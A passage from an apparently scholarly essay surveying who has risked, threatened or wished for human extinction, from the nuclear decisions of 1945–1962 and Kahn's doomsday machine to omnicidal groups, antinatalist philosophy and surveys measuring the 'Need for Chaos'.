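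Nobody on either side of this dispute proposed the nation's death as a goal in itself. The military leaders thought that further fighting would bring better terms, and they were prepared to sacrifice lives to get them. In his memoirs, Togo recalled that the vice chief of the naval staff, Onishi Takijiro, told him on 13 August that Japan would win if it was ready to sacrifice twenty million people. That was more than a quarter of the population of the home islands, but Onishi proposed the sacrifice as a way to win. Togo had opposed him at the time and was in prison as a war criminal when he wrote.

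Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock that night in favour of the single condition, and intervened again on 14 August to accept the Allied reply. Frank says Hirohito gave three reasons at the time: he had lost confidence in the plan for a decisive battle, the bombing was getting worse, and he feared unrest at home. Frank argues in the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* that the atomic bomb moved Hirohito to end the war, while Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet invasion. Herbert Bix points out in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy* that surrender to the Soviet Union would surely have doomed the throne, while the Allied terms left a slim chance of saving it.

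Many accounts of the emperor's motives come from people who wanted to protect him. His closest adviser, Kido Koichi, recalled that Hirohito had offered to end the war whatever happened to him. Hasegawa rejects this as part of a myth that Kido worked to create, and notes that on 30 July, while American incendiary raids were killing thousands, the emperor worried most about the safety of the sacred imperial regalia. *Japan's Struggle to End the War* relies mainly on post-war interrogations, but its investigators could not question Togo, who was awaiting trial, or the army minister, Anami Korechika, who had killed himself.

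The imperial rescript announcing Japan's surrender contains one of the few statements about human extinction by a head of state during a war. In the translation published by Japan Society as *Emperor's surrender statement*, Hirohito tells his subjects that the enemy has a new and cruel bomb, and that further fighting would lead to the obliteration of the Japanese nation and "the total extinction of human civilization". The rescript was meant to justify surrender and present defeat as a service to the world, so it is poor evidence of why he surrendered. But it does suggest that the government expected even soldiers who were ready to die to see the end of civilisation as a reason to stop fighting.

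Before the surrender, Japan's leaders accepted the risk that millions of Japanese would die. They also used that prospect as a threat, because Ketsu Go depended on convincing Americans that Japan would bear such losses. Neither the risk nor the threat extended to humanity as a whole. The case also complicates the idea that subordinates restrain a destructive ruler. Subordinates in Germany obstructed an order to destroy, but some in Japan tried to obstruct the order to stop fighting. Officers attempted a coup on the night of 14 August, and commanders in China and South-East Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, at first refused to surrender. Hirohito had to send personal emissaries to persuade them.

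### Igniting the atmosphere

While these governments fought, a small group of American scientists considered whether their own work might kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, releasing more heat that would spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

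Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it through radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They calculated the ratio of loss to gain at different temperatures, deliberately assuming that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they expected. The loss was always greater than the gain. The ratio was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and a further energy loss that they had left out of the ratio would make ignition harder still. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The report is dated more than a year after the first test explosion in July 1945, but the earlier calculations were done before the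 test.

Accounts differ on how much risk the scientists thought they were taking. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all later generations. But the figure was published second-hand, seventeen years after the fact, and no known calculation produced it. Bethe insisted in later years that the physics had ruled ignition out.

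If Bethe was right about what the scientists believed, they were accepting almost no risk. By Compton's account, they accepted a risk in order to have the bomb before Germany did. Even a sound calculation leaves some chance that someone has overlooked something. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion.

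If Speer's memoirs are correct, Hitler also heard about the danger of a runaway reaction. Speer wrote that in 1942 he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of keeping nuclear fission under control, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was plainly not pleased that the Earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but thought he would not live to see it.

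The story suggests that Hitler saw a burning planet as a loss when he still expected to rule it. Speer is the only witness, he published the story in 1969, and Roy describes how he left out of his memoirs whatever clashed with the image he was building. The anecdote did little for Speer's reputation, which is some reason to believe it. Speer also wrote that physicists had told him a bomb would take years, too long to affect the war, so Hitler's reported attitude was not what kept Germany from building one. We also can't tell from the remark how Hitler would have felt in March 1945.

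### The American war plan

By 1961 the United States had a single plan for using most of its nuclear weapons at once against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, then an adviser on nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation, drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking how many people the plan would kill. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that the Joint Chiefs estimated 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China soon after the attack, rising to 325 million within six months.

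The answer to a further question about the rest of the world added about 100 million deaths in eastern Europe, up to 100 million in western Europe from fallout, depending on the wind, and roughly 100 million in neutral countries and others near the targets, such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. This brought the total to about 600 million, one in five of the people then alive. The total left out deaths from fire, which are hard to predict, and deaths from any Soviet retaliation.

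Ellsberg opposed these plans for the rest of his life and published the figures more than 50 years later, after losing his copies of nuclear documents. He may have misremembered details, but the size of the planned attack is not in doubt.

The planners intended deaths in Soviet and Chinese cities as a consequence of destroying those states, while deaths in Finland or India were a side effect. The whole plan also served as a conditional threat. The planners were not aiming at human extinction, and in 1961 they were hardly even accepting a risk of it, because they did not know how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate. Scientists published the first detailed calculations of this effect, known as "nuclear winter", in 1983. Many researchers still doubt that it would kill everyone, but governments that kept thousands of nuclear weapons after 1983 were accepting whatever chance there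 was that it would.

Some of the people in charge seemed to care very little about how many people died. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the strategist William Kaufmann explained a plan for sparing Soviet cities to General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command. Power replied that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end of the war, the Americans had won. Kaufmann told him to make sure that the two Americans were a man and a woman. Kaufmann was the source of the story, and Power was probably exaggerating to annoy him, but Power commanded the bombers and missiles that would have delivered much of a US nuclear attack.

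Leaders with no such bravado also took enormous risks. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If he meant a war fought under something like the 1961 plan, even the lower figure implies 200 million expected deaths. Kennedy may have spoken loosely, or meant a smaller war. But he and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had both taken steps they knew could lead to war, and both were relieved when it did not happen.

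### What Mao and Castro proposed to accept

Mao Zedong talked about nuclear war in a way that alarmed even his allies. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he estimated that a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. If half died, he said, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and after some years there would be 2.7 billion people again. China's government published these remarks in 1963, during its quarrel with Moscow, so the evidence for them does not come only from his opponents.

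Taken literally, Mao was willing to accept 1.35 billion deaths in exchange for a socialist world. He also explicitly rejected the idea that a war would wipe out humanity, which he attributed to a foreign statesman he had argued with. His reasoning depends on survivors having children and living under socialism, so it doesn't support extinction as an aim. He came closer to indifference in January 1955, when he told the Finnish ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the Earth, it would hardly matter to the universe as a whole, though it might be a major event for the solar system.

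Mao may have been bluffing. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and the United States had hinted at using its own. Such a threat is much weaker if its target appears not to care. Mao also acted more cautiously than he spoke. He shelled islands held by his Chinese rivals in 1958 but avoided a direct war with the United States, and on the day of its first nuclear test China promised never to use such weapons first. But his policies at home caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people from 1959 to 1961, which makes it harder to dismiss what he said as a bluff.

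On the night of 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro expected an American attack on Cuba within one to three days. He dictated a letter to Khrushchev, who could have acted on its request. Castro wrote that if the United States invaded in order to occupy the island, the Soviet Union must never let it strike first with nuclear weapons. He said that would be the moment to eliminate the danger for ever, in legitimate self-defence, however harsh and terrible the solution.

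Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike. On 30 October, after agreeing to withdraw his missiles, he answered that such an attack would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have suffered most. He called the proposal wrong and said that communists did not fight imperialism in order to die. Castro replied the next day that he had not suggested an unprovoked attack, only a response once an invasion had begun. The Cuban government published the exchange in 1990. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, given what he now knew, it had not been worth it.

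The letters are strong evidence because both men wrote them privately during the crisis, and each expected the other to act on them. Castro wanted to destroy American power and would accept the destruction of his own country to do so. He did not mention everyone's death, which was at most a risk he was prepared to run. Khrushchev had accepted a considerable risk of war by sending the missiles to Cuba, yet he drew back when an ally urged him to go further. But Khrushchev still had a great deal to lose, unlike the German leadership in 1945, and Castro may have felt that he had little left to lose.

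### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

In all these cases, the weapons existed to win or prevent a war, and the risk of killing everyone was incidental. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, considered what would happen if a government built a weapon designed solely to kill everyone. He imagined a device buried deep underground, where no enemy could reach it, and connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, the computer would set off the device without human approval.

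The automation addresses a weakness in ordinary deterrence. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, its surviving leaders may see no point in killing millions of people in return, and an enemy who foresees this may doubt the threat. The machine makes retaliation almost certain, because no survivor has to make the decision. It also makes the attacker's loss as large as possible, because the attacker's own country would be destroyed too. It works only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one would have to announce it.

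Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, certain to operate, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought the doomsday machine might do well on every count except control, and he rejected it for that reason, because a failure, however unlikely, would kill far too many people and nobody could stop it.

Better deterrence does not necessarily make people safer. Suppose an ordinary arsenal has a 1 percent chance each year of ending in a war that kills 300 million people, while a doomsday machine that would kill everyone has a 0.1 percent chance each year of going off. With three billion people alive, roughly the population in 1960, both would cause an average of three million deaths a year. The machine would make war a tenth as likely without saving any lives on average, and over fifty years it would carry about a 5 percent chance of human extinction.

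Kahn wrote that almost everyone who heard him describe the doomsday machine rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. This was his impression from lectures and briefings, not a survey, and his listeners gave up nothing by rejecting an imaginary device. No government is known to have built one, although Kahn guessed that it might cost 10 to 100 billion dollars, which a superpower could have afforded. He pressed his audiences to say how many deaths they would accept if killing everyone was too many, because existing policy already threatened to kill hundreds of millions.

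The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, and put it into service in 1985. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and compare it with Kahn's machine. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and officials who began talking about it in the 1990s, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it. David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

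As Yarynich described it, the leadership would first have to activate the system in a crisis. A small team of officers in a protected bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the high command and for sensor readings that indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both happened, the officers could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, which would launch at their targets.

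Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter was built to launch the existing arsenal, which nobody had designed to kill all of humanity. It also needed people to switch it on and others to decide whether to fire. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would still follow if the attack was real.

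Both devices are conditional threats, though a secret one is a threat only in a weak sense. According to Yarynich, Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker, but the leadership rejected it. Other former officials described the system that entered service as more automatic than he did. If he was right, Soviet leaders chose to keep the last human decision in nuclear retaliation when they could have removed it.

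## Groups and individuals who said they wanted humanity to end

A few people have said openly that they want humanity to end. Unlike the officials who planned for nuclear war, who could have killed hundreds of millions of people and mostly hoped never to do so, these people had almost no means of acting on their wish. Their statements show that the wish exists, but it is harder to tell how many of them meant every human being, and why none of them came close to causing extinction.

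### Sorting people by what they want

The philosopher Émile Torres has compiled several catalogues of people who said they wanted humanity to end. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth can reach a "doomsday button", and asks who would press it on purpose. Someone who wanted extinction would have to place no value on their own survival and want everyone else to die. Most governments fail the first condition, and so do most terrorists, since even a suicide bomber usually dies to help his group survive. Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that the Irish Republican Army, for example, could hardly reclaim Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

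The remaining candidates are environmental extremists, some religious movements, individuals with private grudges, and AI systems more intelligent than people. Torres found groups that had sought catastrophic violence and groups that had killed themselves, but no notable group that wanted to do both. In 1997, for example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves because they expected to board a spacecraft, but they harmed nobody else.

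Pressing a button takes almost no effort and cannot fail, so the test can only identify people who wish for extinction. That wish may pass within the hour, while a real attempt would take years. Torres also has to guess who would press the button, and guesses that the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 would have. Eric Harris, one of them, had written in his journal that nobody should survive, which supports the guess in his case. But the pair were far from able to threaten humanity, since even their largest bombs, placed in the school cafeteria, failed to explode.

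Torres's later work focused more on what such people want to happen. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, provoking global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. These goals are largely independent of motive. For example, two people who love wilderness equally may disagree about whether protecting it requires the end of industry or the end of humanity. Pursuing any of the first three goals on a large enough scale might also cause extinction.

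The other main study, *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), has a wider scope, covering any non-state violence that aims at extinction or at a global collapse of civilisation. It describes three kinds of belief that could motivate such violence. Cathartic utopians think that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Extreme environmentalists think that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that other living things can flourish. Strong negative utilitarians think that only reducing suffering matters, and that an empty world would contain none. Kallenborn and Ackerman had seen no violent group explicitly adopt this last view.

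They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate the rest. They find this less alarming than it sounds, because one person would struggle to do it alone, and a group would need members who shared the aim. Far fewer belief systems could unite a group around extinction than could lead one disturbed person to want it. They also find that past groups' ambitions vastly exceeded their abilities, and they judge the danger extremely low in the near to medium term.

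### Groups that expected to survive

In November 1971 two Chicago college students, Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, founded a group called RISE. Schwandner wrote in a six-page manifesto that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that it had to be wiped out except for a select few who would live in harmony with nature. According to a case study quoted in Koerner's *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (2013), he planned for sixteen members, in eight couples, who would repopulate the Earth.

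The students obtained and grew several kinds of disease-causing bacteria. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) reports that they first meant to attack the whole world, then narrowed the target to five states around Chicago. The prosecutor said that members were to be immunised beforehand, according to the N.Z. Press Association report *Poison plot alleged*. The same report quoted a city water official who said there had been "no overt act" and called the affair a rumour. He had good reason to calm the public, but he was right that no attack had taken place.

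Police arrested both founders on 18 January 1972, about two months after they started the group. Schwandner was 19 and Pera was 18. They skipped bail in March and fled to Cuba. Pera came home in 1975 and received five years' probation. Schwandner reportedly died after a beating in a Cuban prison (Petaque and Braden, *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, 1978).

RISE is the closest of these cases to a plan for omnicide, but its founders wanted humanity to continue. They intended to spare sixteen of the about 3.8 billion people alive in 1972. A population that small could easily have died out through accident, infertility or inbreeding, so the founders accepted a large risk of extinction even if their plan succeeded.

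Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had far greater resources. The Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles* puts its early following at over 10,000 people in Japan and 35,000 in Russia. The group ran electronics businesses and restaurants and required members to sign over their estates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Its members included trained chemists, biologists and physicians.

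Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, taught that the world would soon end and that only his followers would survive. In 1990 he and other members ran for the Japanese parliament and lost badly. The movement then turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes. Tucker counts at least ten attempts to spread biological agents, all of which failed. But in March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. According to Tucker, the group's chemical attacks killed at least twenty people in total.

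Scholars disagree about what Aum wanted. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), took seriously its wish to bring about the end of the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara came to believe Aum had to start the final war, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who also interviewed members, concluded that they expected others to start the war and hoped to survive it and hold power afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists similarly reports a prophecy that the United States would begin the war by attacking Japan.

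Tucker lists ordinary motives for Aum's attacks alongside the wish to prove a prophecy, including eliminating enemies and rivals, trying to stop an adverse court ruling, and seizing the Japanese government. Several of these would make no sense if nobody were going to survive. On either reading of the doctrine, Aum belongs under the goal of apocalyptic war, and its leaders expected a future in which they would be in charge.

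Smaller movements have had similar hopes. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an American militia of perhaps a hundred people, expected a race war to precede the return of Christ. Federal agents surrounded its compound in Arkansas in 1985 and found a store of poison that members had planned to put in city water supplies.

Groups that use apocalyptic language do not always want humanity to end. In *Agential Risks*, Torres lists Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, but *Who would destroy the world?* argues that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The second view fits the group's prophecies better, since they include a victorious Muslim army. Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, warned in 2020 that leaders of apocalyptic groups often stress the end of the world when they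 need recruits and play it down when their fortunes improve.

### Fewer people, or no industry

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, wanted to end industrial civilisation. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted sixteen bombs, which he built alone in a cabin in Montana, killing three people and injuring 23. The FBI identified him only after his brother recognised the style of his published manifesto. In it, he accepted that many people would die if the industrial system broke down suddenly. Billions depend on modern farming and transport, so the deaths could have been enormous, but they would have been a side effect. He wanted the survivors to live closer to nature.

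Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer, is often cited as someone who wanted humanity dead. In 1994 the journalist Dana Milbank reported him as saying that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die". The world then had about 5.6 billion people, so even a hundred million deaths would have left 98 percent alive. Linkola argued for a much smaller population living simply under strict rule. He had readers and admirers in Finland, but he led no armed group and attempted no attack.

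His remark was about mass killing, the first of Torres's four goals. Even if it had been about extinction, it would have been weak evidence of a plan, because he was a provocative writer talking to a reporter about an imaginary button.

### People who wanted nobody left

The Gaia Liberation Front, an obscure environmental group, called for human extinction. Its manifesto describes humans as an alien species and a cancer that must be removed from the planet. The group wanted no survivors, even to found a better society, so it is the clearest example of Torres's fourth goal. Researchers know the group almost entirely from this document and have not linked it to any attack. The group may not have been sincere. The manifesto's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", comes from Jonathan Swift's satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and the Church of Euthanasia, a group known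 for provocative jokes, published the manifesto on its website.

A 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research into a disease that would kill all humans and no other species, and referred to humans by an obscene mock-Latin name. The writer may have been joking, and nothing in the notice shows whether the appeal was sincere, but even a joke can give a sincere reader the idea.

James Lee was plainly sincere. On 1 September 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington, carrying a gun and explosives. He wanted the channel to broadcast programmes on reversing civilisation, and people to stop having children. After several hours he aimed at a hostage and police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised every human on Earth. This would cause extinction without killing anyone, but against the wishes of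 nearly everyone alive.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, but the clinic's embryos survived. The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism and said that Bartkus held nihilistic ideas. In a recording that investigators linked to him, the speaker complained that nobody had asked for his consent before bringing him into existence.

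In June prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park of Washington State, with supplying explosive ingredients. They said both men believed in antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and in "pro-mortalism", the view that people are better off dying sooner. Park died in custody that month, before he could be tried.

If investigators described his motive correctly, Bartkus acted on a view that implies there should eventually be no people. His attack could do almost nothing to bring this about, because well over a hundred million children are born each year and few of their parents need a fertility clinic. The attack is better understood as a protest against birth than as a step in a plan to end it. It does show that some people will kill and die for such a view, a possibility that Kallenborn and Ackerman had treated two years earlier as mainly philosophical.

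### Philosophical arguments for ending humanity

Most of the people in these cases hated humanity, expected a prophecy to come true, or were desperate. But a calm and kind person could also conclude that humanity ought to end. Some philosophers have argued for that conclusion or shown that others' principles lead to it.

The Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published the best-known example in 1958, as an objection to strong negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness no weight. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people would certainly suffer if humanity survived, while using the weapon would reduce future human suffering to zero. Under the theory, the ruler would therefore have a duty to kill everyone. Smart thought this "benevolent world-exploder" would be wicked, so he rejected the theory.

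One reply is to give happiness some weight. If the value of a future is its happiness minus ten times its suffering, and an empty world has a value of zero, then a future with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth 10, and ending it would be wrong. But a future with 5 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth −5, so the ruler would again have a duty to end humanity. This reply protects humanity only if life is good enough. A firmer reply is that people have a right not to be killed, even if killing them would lead to a better total. Someone can think that reducing suffering is the most important goal and still accept limits on how to pursue it.

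Negative utilitarians also point out that a real attempt to end humanity would probably fail and leave the survivors worse off. Suppose the ordinary future contains 100 units of suffering, the aftermath of a failed attempt contains 150, and a successful attempt leaves none. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of success then leads to 148.5 units on average. The attempt reduces expected suffering only if its chance of success exceeds one in three. Torres similarly concludes that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone. This argument should deter a small group with crude weapons, but it gives little protection against Smart's ruler, whose weapon always works.

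If animal suffering counts, an Earth without people would still contain a great deal of it, and nobody would be there to relieve any of it. A negative utilitarian might therefore want humanity to survive, or might want to end all sentient life.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson replied in *The World Destruction Argument* (2021) that ordinary utilitarians face much the same problem as negative utilitarians. If the right act is the one that produces the most happiness minus suffering, it could be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings.

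The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann proposed that humanity should agree to end itself. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he argued that suffering outweighs pleasure and always will, and that people go on living because they wrongly expect happiness, first in this life, then in an afterlife, and finally in a better society for their descendants. He believed that an unconscious will produces everything that exists. In his view, suicide would achieve nothing, and neither would human extinction alone, because the will would create new beings to suffer.

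Hartmann's remedy was for humanity to decide collectively to stop willing, which he thought would end the world itself. For this to happen, most of the will at work in the world had to be concentrated in humanity, people had to generally understand that existence is futile, and communication had to be good enough for them to decide together. He told his readers to take part in the progress of civilisation because he thought only an educated and connected humanity could make the decision.

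Hardly anyone now accepts Hartmann's metaphysics, and without it there is no reason to think a shared decision could end the universe. His claim that suffering outweighs pleasure is also hard to test, because most people say they are glad to be alive and he had to dismiss their reports as illusion. His book nevertheless went through many editions, and he lived quietly in Berlin until 1906. A follower of his reasoning had no cause to kill anyone, since killing people would only delay the shared decision.

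Contemporary antinatalists want humanity to end more gently, by people no longer having children. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that when someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So he thinks never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. He concludes that being born is always a harm and that humanity should die out.

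Critics reply that Benatar judges the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure by different standards. If the first can be good when nobody benefits, they argue, the second can be bad when nobody is deprived. Benatar answers that this asymmetry explains other common beliefs. For instance, most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would live in agony, but no duty to create a happy one.

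Even if Benatar is right, his argument does not justify killing. He distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living and death usually harms them. He therefore favours extinction through people choosing not to have children, and opposes killing as a means to it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in the United States in 1991, takes the same position for environmental reasons, and Torres notes that it rejects violence and coercion.

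Humanity would end by choice only if nearly everyone chose not to have children, because even 1 percent of today's population could keep the species going. Someone who cares about respecting each person's choice can accept that humanity will probably continue, but someone who cares only that it ends will be frustrated and may be drawn to forced sterilisation or killing. Not everyone who hopes for extinction is a danger, and a childless couple should not be treated as a milder version of Bartkus.

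### Whether the aim weakens the group

RISE lasted two months and the Gaia Liberation Front left little more than a manifesto. One explanation is that wanting humanity to end makes it hard to organise. Recruits usually hope to gain something, if only a better world for their children, and a group that wants nobody left cannot offer that. RISE promised its members places in the new population, and Aum promised survival. Someone who objects to the aim also has an unusually strong reason to inform on the group, because the plan would kill their family. A police informant knew about RISE and could remember what three of the four letters in its name stood for.

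A would-be attacker also needs colleagues who can do difficult work in secret for years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* notes that such attacks may be beyond even well-organised and well-funded groups, partly because terrorists rarely do complex research. Despair makes this harder still, because someone who wants to die soon is unlikely to start a project that takes years.

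But some groups have recruited and lasted despite aims that most people would find repellent. Heaven's Gate held together for about two decades, and its members ran a web design business before they died. Aum began in the 1980s as a yoga school, and many people joined for the meditation, the discipline or the promise of enlightenment. Its leaders adopted the programme of mass killing after they had followers, money and laboratories, and they hid it from most members. A leader who came to want extinction could likewise use an existing group and hide the aim from most of its members. According to police reports cited in Cultic Studies Review (2002), Aum's successor still had about 650 full-time leaders and teachers and up to 2,000 followers, though the group said it had renounced Asahara's violent teachings.

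Aum's weapons programme also failed for reasons unrelated to extinction. Its biologists made mistakes, its leaders were impatient, and secrecy kept its specialists from getting help. A group that wanted only to take over Japan would have had the same problems. Most terrorist groups are small and short-lived, so the failures of those that wanted everyone dead are informative only if they failed more often than the rest.

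The sample is too small to show that wanting extinction keeps a group small. Suppose that one terrorist group in twenty becomes large and well organised, and that historians know of five groups that sincerely wanted extinction, which is a generous count. Even if their aim made no difference, the chance that all five would stay small is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.

The sample is also biased because catalogues contain people who published manifestos, kept diaries or were caught, and a careful person with the same aim would avoid all three. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly point out that failed attacks may differ from a successful one in the features that matter. They add that a weak group might do great harm by sabotaging efforts to prevent a disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. That would take far less skill than an attack, but it would work only if an asteroid were already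 on its way.

Governments can organise weapons programmes on a large scale. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, at least 30,000 people are thought to have worked for Biopreparat, the main civilian arm of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. They had funding, factories and a patriotic reason to take part. Yet *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop a weapon that would threaten humanity's existence.

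In 2020, the researchers Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared weak and powerful actors using a model in which an attacker must complete a series of difficult steps. If there are five steps, and a state has a 50 percent chance of completing each while a small group has a 10 percent chance, the state succeeds about 3 percent of the time and the small group one time in 100,000. More than 3,000 small groups would be needed to pose as much danger as one state whose leaders had the same aim.

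## What surveys and personality research measure

Unlike lists of people who have published manifestos or planted bombs, surveys of thousands of people could show how common the wish for extinction is among everyone else. But researchers have seldom asked about extinction itself, and the answers to related questions are easy to misread.

### The Need for Chaos

The best-known of these questions concern a state of mind called the Need for Chaos. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe it as a wish to start afresh by tearing down the existing order and its institutions. To find out why some Americans spread damaging rumours about politicians of every party, including their own, they ran eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in total.

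Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the statements are that society should be burned to the ground, that institutions are beyond repair and need tearing down, and that the respondent thinks "just let them all burn" when considering institutions. Three others are about enjoying natural disasters abroad, needing chaos to escape boredom, and wanting to destroy beautiful things. The statement closest to extinction is about fantasizing that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

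Most people rejected these statements. In the first survey, of 1,004 adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 on the seven-point scale. To find out how many people agreed strongly, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, put the statements to 12,250 people in four countries and statistically grouped respondents with similar answers. The "High Chaos" group averaged about 6 out of 7 on every statement and made up 3 percent of the sample in the United Kingdom, 5 percent in the United States, 8 percent in Australia and 10 percent in Canada. Another 8 to 13 percent were "Rebuilders", who mostly rejected destruction for its own sake but were much more open to tearing institutions down. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts the share of Americans who desire chaos at about 15 percent.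 That matches the two American groups combined, and two-thirds of those people are Rebuilders.

Agreeing that institutions should burn is very different from wanting everyone dead. The Rebuilders averaged 4.4 on letting institutions burn but 3.5 on the disaster fantasy, slightly on the disagreeing side of the midpoint. The High Chaos group endorsed the fantasy, averaging 6.1, but even the fantasy leaves survivors, as the founders of RISE intended to. Petersen and colleagues think that chaos-seekers hope to rise in the disorder. Scores were highest among people who would take big risks for status and who also felt lonely or near the bottom of society. Human extinction would defeat their aim because there would be no society left in which to gain status.

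The Need for Chaos scale did predict people's stated willingness to share hostile rumours, which rose by about ten percentage points with each standard deviation on the scale, whichever party the rumours attacked. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes a later study whose researchers thought the role of chaos was more nuanced than earlier work had implied. Forwarding a rumour also takes only a few seconds, and Petersen and colleagues measured only what people said they would do.

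Some of the strongest answers may also be careless ones. All seven statements express a wish for chaos, so a respondent who clicks "agree" on every one without reading gets a high score. Petersen and colleagues therefore added two statements in favour of order and found that the spread of scores hardly changed. But when Bertrams and Krispenz tested a translation on 817 people in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (2026), the two added statements had little to do with the other seven and seemed to measure something else, so they may be a poor check on careless agreement.

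The German study also included a short measure of misanthropy, which had a correlation of 0.29 with the original seven Need for Chaos statements. Differences in misanthropy therefore account for only about 8 percent of the differences in Need for Chaos scores. Some people who score high may hate humanity, but the Need for Chaos scale is not a good way to find people who do.

### How bad people think extinction would be

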